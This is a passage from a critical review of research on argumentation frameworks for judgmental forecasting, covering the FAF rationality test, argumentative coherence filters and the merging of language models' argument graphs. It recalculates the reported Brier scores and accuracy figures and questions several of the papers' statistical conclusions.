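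The 2022 papers mention explainable AI only as an area where others have used argumentation, and neither tests whether people understand or trust a group forecast more when they can see the tree. Gorur and colleagues list explaining the combined prediction as future work. It is fair to call the debate in a FAF transparent, but the framework does not yet include an explanation of the resulting forecast.

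### Calculating the forecast from the arguments

The gap would close if the arguments determined the number, as they do in ArgEval, a decision-support system by Dejl et al. (2026). A language model finds the arguments, and the system calculates its prediction from the resulting framework. The framework is therefore a faithful explanation, meaning that it accurately describes how the prediction came about.

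*Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2025) applies the same idea to groups of language models. Each model produces its own graph of scored arguments about a claim. The system merges similar arguments that play the same role, gives each merged argument the average or maximum of the original base scores, and runs DF-QuAD on the combined graph.

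Combining the forecasters' argument graphs can give quite a different answer from averaging their conclusions. In the paper's small example, one graph has a pro with a base score of 0.8 and a con with 0.2. The other has a pro with 0.4 and a con with 0.7, and two weak arguments support the con. The strengths that follow are calculated from the paper's base scores. DF-QuAD gives the claim a strength of 0.80 in the first graph and about 0.29 in the second, for an average of 0.55. The system merges the two cons but keeps the pros separate, and the claim's strength in the combined graph is 0.66. If it had merged the pros too, the result would be 0.52. Every step can be inspected, but the forecast in this example changes by 14 percentage points depending on whether the system treats two arguments as the same.

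Toni, Rago and Cyras (2023), in *Forecasting with jury-based probabilistic argumentation*, stay closer to probability theory. Their method treats forecasters as jurors who share a set of arguments but have their own probabilities. It follows the constellation approach, in which probabilities describe which arguments belong in the graph. In a simplified example, a juror gives a 50% chance that the argument for cancelling the Olympics applies and, independently, a 40% chance that the only argument attacking it applies. The argument for cancellation then applies without being attacked with probability $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$. In one version, each juror's probabilities come from a Bayesian network, a diagram of how uncertain facts depend on one another. The method then combines the jurors' forecasts into a group forecast.

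Gorur and colleagues point out that this method has no coherence test. It needs one less than a FAF does, because a forecast calculated from a juror's own probabilities cannot contradict them. However, jurors must supply those probabilities, and a Bayesian network takes far more work than a few votes. Methods that calculate the forecast can also use only what someone has entered, whereas a FAF member can act, within the permitted range, on a hunch nobody has stated.

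## What the experiments found

In 2022, Irwin and colleagues tested FAFs by running four old online debates through the rationality test and holding a small live contest between Arg&Forecast users and people in a chatroom. Their group's later experiments tested successors to the FAF, mostly on language models.

### The replay of four online debates

The debates came from Good Judgment Open, a public website where volunteers forecast world events and comment on each other's reasoning. On the four questions, 242 anonymous users had posted 698 forecasts and 1,072 comments. They had not built argument trees or voted on them, so the researchers used software to reconstruct the trees and votes. A topic-modelling program, which groups texts by the words they share, sorted the posts by subject and date, and each group became one debate. The mean forecast from that period served as the proposal. The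 software then recorded a vote of 1 if it found signs that a user approved of an argument and 0 if it found signs of disapproval. Most users had not mentioned most arguments, and the software recorded those votes as 0.5. This produced about 4,700 votes.

When a forecast failed the rationality test, the program replaced it with the nearest permitted number. Each user's latest forecast counted every day until the user made another. The researchers compared the resulting Brier scores with those of the original forecasts, using a plain mean throughout rather than the weighted one.

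The replay tests only the filter. Both sets of forecasts came from the same people after the same discussion, so comparing them can't show whether argument trees lead to better discussions. In a real FAF, a blocked member could also change votes or add an argument, but the program could only change the forecast. The researchers report no check of how accurately the software identified people's opinions. Because a vote of 0.5 isn't neutral, the shape of the tree must have determined much of the confidence score of anyone who said little.

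The paper gives these Brier scores. The percentages are calculated from them:

| Question | Original forecasts | After the rationality test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 0.1187 | 0.1013 | 15% better |
| Q2 | 0.1741 | 0.2160 | 24% worse |
| Q3 | 0.0227 | 0.0121 | 47% better |
| Q4 | 0.5518 | 0.5263 | 5% better |
| All | 0.2170 | 0.2039 | 6% better |

Irwin and colleagues report an average improvement of 33%, which does not follow from these numbers. The overall row shows a 6% improvement. The four percentage changes average about 11%, or 22% without the question where results got worse.

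The 6% improvement may be too high. The overall score for the original forecasts, 0.217, is the plain mean of the four scores above it. The plain mean for the tested forecasts is 0.2139, but the reported score is 0.2039. If this is a one-digit error, the overall improvement is about 1%.

Three improvements out of four is weak evidence, because at least three scores would improve 31% of the time if the test had no effect and each score was equally likely to rise or fall. On Q4, both scores are more than twice the know-nothing baseline of 0.25.

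### How many forecasts failed the test

The paper's figure of 82% for irrational forecasts may be too high. The program found 131 forecasts that were too high for the user's votes, 135 that were too low, and 305 that moved too far from the proposal. These add up to 571, which is 82% of 698, but this total counts a forecast twice if it breaks two rules, which can easily happen. For example, if the proposal is 0.5 and a user's confidence score is −0.1, a forecast of 0.7 goes in the wrong direction and also moves by 40% when the limit is 10%.

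The 82% figure is correct if the program recorded only one violation per forecast. If it recorded every violation, the true share of forecasts with a violation could be as low as 45%, the smallest share consistent with the counts on each question. Either figure is high for a test meant to detect lapses in reasoning, especially when software estimated the votes. Some of the users labelled "irrational" probably had good reasons that the software did not capture.

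### The missing control

The most serious problem with the replay is that the filter could have lowered the scores even if the arguments contributed nothing. The proposal was the mean of the period's forecasts, so every correction moved a user's forecast towards that mean. The filter pulled back forecasts that had moved too far from the mean and moved those on the wrong side almost exactly onto it.

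Such moves can improve individual scores without changing the group forecast. Suppose three people forecast 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. Their mean is 0.5 and their average Brier score is 0.337, whether or not the event happens. If each person moves halfway to the mean, their forecasts become 0.35, 0.45 and 0.70, and the average score drops to 0.272, a 19% improvement that doesn't require anyone to read an argument. Irwin and colleagues describe their group figure as an "aggregated (mean) Brier score", which suggests that they averaged individual scores rather than scoring the mean forecast.

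The individual scores fit this explanation. The filter helped the people who were furthest off and slightly hurt the best, as pulling everyone towards the middle would. On Q1 the worst score improved from 1 to 0.41, while the best went from a perfect 0 to 0.02. On Q3 the worst improved from 0.83 to 0.09, while the best went from 0 to 0.0003.

The votes probably had some effect too, because they determined which side of the mean a forecast could be on. If most users have positive confidence scores, the filter raises the low forecasts to the mean and leaves many of the high ones above it, so the group's average goes up. Pulling forecasts evenly towards their mean should not make the average score worse, so the 24% deterioration on Q2 suggests that the votes moved the group's average in the wrong direction. On Q3, where the average confidence score was −0.44 and no forecast was too low for its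 user's votes, the same effect may have helped.

The filter had another advantage over the original forecasts. Each proposal included forecasts from the whole period, so the program could correct an early forecast using a mean that partly reflected later news, which the original forecaster didn't have.

Shuffling the votes among users and running the same filter again would be a fairly easy way to separate these effects. If the shuffled votes did about as well as the real ones, the improvement would have come from the averaging. Another check would be to move every forecast a fixed fraction of the way to the mean and see whether the rationality test does any better than that. The paper reports neither comparison.

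### The contest with a chatroom

The live study was closer to a FAF's intended use because people debated in one. In the AAMAS abstract by Irwin and colleagues, one group used Arg&Forecast in a real-time forecasting challenge while a control group talked in a chatroom, a variation on the focus groups that some forecasters use. The Arg&Forecast group had a 21% lower Brier score, made 151% more contributions to the debate and entered 57% more forecasts than the control group.

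The abstract describes the study as small but does not give the number of participants or questions, or explain how the researchers divided people into groups. It reports that the platform group "significantly outperformed" the other but mentions no significance test. With few people and questions, one good forecaster in the platform group could produce a 21% difference.

The activity figures are also hard to interpret. Arg&Forecast users must enter each argument separately, whereas one chat message can contain several, and the researchers do not explain in the abstract how they counted messages. Users must also make a new forecast in every debate. More entries could therefore reflect more thought or just the platform's requirements. The result is encouraging enough to justify a proper trial, and Irwin and colleagues wrote that there was an "immediate need for larger scale human experiments".

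### Argumentative coherence

In 2025 Gorur and colleagues tested argumentative coherence, their simpler successor to the rationality test. It compares the forecast with one adjustable threshold, and the strength that the forecaster's votes give to the claim that the event will happen with another. A forecast passes if both numbers fall on the same side of their thresholds. The researchers discarded forecasts that failed.

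Suppose a claim has one supporting and one attacking argument, and a forecaster rejects the first and accepts the second. Both votes then count against the claim at 0.5 each. They pool to 0.75, and the claim's strength falls from 0.5 to 0.125. A forecast of 85% from this person is incoherent if both thresholds are 0.5. (The paper uses this case as an illustration; the strength is calculated from its definitions.)

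The first of three studies took place at a London science festival in June 2024, where 169 visitors used ArguCast. The researchers compared the average forecasts with betting odds or, for Nvidia, with the forecast on the website Metaculus. They set the strength threshold at 0.5 and tried two forecast thresholds, one at 50% and one at the benchmark itself:

| Question | Benchmark | Everyone | Coherent, threshold at 50% | Coherent, threshold at benchmark |
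|---|---|---|---|---|
| England to win Euro 2024 | 20% | 38.1% (83 people) | 39.0% (31) | 34.9% (27) |
| Labour majority in the UK election | 95% | 60.7% (54) | 61.4% (25) | 63.3% (6) |
| Nvidia to become the most profitable company | 80% | 59.8% (38) | 65.1% (20) | 77.0% (6) |

With the threshold at the benchmark, filtering moved all three averages towards the benchmark, but two of them are averages of only six people. If individual forecasts vary by about 25 percentage points, the average of six people chosen at random will typically be off by about 10. The Labour shift of under three points is therefore negligible, and the Nvidia shift of 17 is suggestive at best. The filter is also partly circular, because someone whose arguments balance exactly can pass it only by forecasting close to the benchmark. Gorur and colleagues did no statistical tests because the sample was small, yet they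 conclude that coherence improves accuracy.

England lost the final and Labour won a majority of seats, so the benchmark favoured the correct outcome on both questions. Filtering at a 50% threshold made the average forecast on the England question slightly worse.

The second study used far more data. The researchers turned 595 questions from Good Judgment Open into 2,923 claims, one for each possible answer, and asked four small language models for forecasts. Each model also produced arguments for and against every claim and scored them, either one on each side or several. The table gives the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, with the share of claims that passed the coherence test in brackets:

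| Model | All claims | Coherent, one argument per side | Coherent, several arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 77% | 80% (55%) | 81% (78%) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 75% | 78% (58%) | 75% (57%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 82% (44%) | 79% (71%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 80% (59%) | 73% (66%) |

Coherent forecasts were more accurate in seven of the eight comparisons and equally accurate in the other. This suggests that a mismatch between a forecaster's arguments and forecast is a warning sign, and it is better evidence than the festival's. But the filter gets its higher accuracy by leaving many questions unanswered, and the ones it keeps may be easier. It also discards many good forecasts. The table's figures imply that Llama 3 was right on about 69% of the claims that the one-argument filter discarded. For GPT-4o mini the figure was about 53%, so the filter was much better at finding that model's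 weak forecasts.

If each of the 595 questions has one correct answer, only about 20% of the 2,923 claims are true, so a program that always answered "no" would be right about 80% of the time. None of the four models beat that on the full set. Filtering might raise accuracy simply by keeping more of the claims that a model rejects. The paper doesn't give Brier scores or the proportion of true claims in each filtered set, which would help settle this.

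The third study tested whether ordinary people share this idea of coherence. Gorur and colleagues recruited 100 people online and kept the 46 who passed every attention check. Each participant saw four small debates with the votes and forecast of a fictional forecaster called Alex, and said whether they agreed with the forecast. Their answers matched the coherence test in 96 of 184 cases (52%). Participants were much more lenient than the test: they accepted 65% of the forecasts, while only 30% passed it. They accepted coherent forecasts more often than incoherent ones (79% versus 59%).

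The researchers infer that people are not naturally coherent and so need a filter, but the results fit equally well with the test being too strict. A third of Alex's forecasts were exactly 50%, which the test rejects whenever the votes lean even slightly to one side, though many people would call 50% sensible when there are only two or three arguments. Agreeing with someone else's forecast is also different from making a coherent one. Because the questions were fictional, the study can't show whether the test or the participants' judgment was more reliable.

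The paper also reports that people agreed with the test more often when the debates were more complex, the opposite of what the researchers expected. It treats this result as statistically significant for all three measures of complexity (votes, breadth and depth). This seems to be a mistake, because the table lists variances of about 0.25 as standard deviations, which should be about 0.5 for a yes/no result near 50%. Recalculating from the paper's counts with the correct value changes the p-values from 0.009, 0.04 and 0.002 to roughly 0.12, 0.19 and 0.07. None is below the usual 0.05 cutoff, so there is little reason to think that complexity made people more coherent.

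### Merging the arguments of language models

In a paper for AAMAS 2026, Gorur and colleagues tested their system that merges language models' argument graphs, dropping the FAF's debate and voting. The models never reply to one another, and no rationality test compares their arguments with a forecast. The researchers leave interactive debate to future work.

The experiments used six small models on the same 2,923 claims and on 388 Metaculus questions. Some agents relied on the model's existing knowledge, while others also received summaries of up to five relevant articles from the New York Times or the Guardian. Each graph had one argument for the claim and one against it, and some graphs added a second layer with a pro and a con for each of those arguments. The claim started at either 0.5 or the model's own estimate. The researchers then combined the graphs in groups of two and three.

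Adding news articles greatly improved accuracy in some cases but not in others. On the Metaculus questions, with one argument per side and a starting score of 0.5, the accuracy of the model Gemma-2 rose from 68% to 81% with either newspaper. On the Good Judgment claims, it fell from 79% to 76% or 78%, depending on the newspaper. The system could use any article published before a question closed, so some of the gain may come from articles that appeared when the answer was already fairly clear.

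Merging sometimes gave a better result than either model alone. Starting from their own estimates, Mixtral and Mistral scored 70% and 71% separately on the Good Judgment claims and 74% together. But in the full results, which Gorur and colleagues published in an extended version, the best pairs and trios only equal the best single-agent scores of 79% on the Good Judgment claims and 82% on Metaculus. Always answering "no" would also score about 79% on the Good Judgment claims. Combining agents could still help someone who doesn't know in advance which one is best, but the experiments do not compare merging with the obvious alternative, a simple average of the agents' forecasts.

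Merging deeper graphs also gave some very poor results. Some trios with a second layer of arguments scored below 30% on the Good Judgment claims, close to the roughly 20% that a program would get by calling every claim true. Gorur and colleagues suggest that irrelevant arguments in the second layer caused the weaker results at that depth.

They also suggest that merging helps most when agents bring complementary arguments, and they report the largest gains from agents with different news sources. This is plausible, since a second agent with the same evidence adds little, but the detailed results are mixed. On the Good Judgment claims, the arguments that Mixtral drew from the Guardian overlapped by more than 90% with those that Mistral drew from the New York Times. With one argument per side and a starting score of 0.5, the two agents scored 61% and 59% alone and 67% together when the system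 kept the higher score for each merged argument. Gemma with the Guardian and Gemma-2 with the New York Times had no overlap, and went from 72% and 76% alone to 78% together. The pair with nearly identical arguments gained more, though these are only two of many pairs. The published tables would allow a proper test that compares overlap with improvement across all the pairs.
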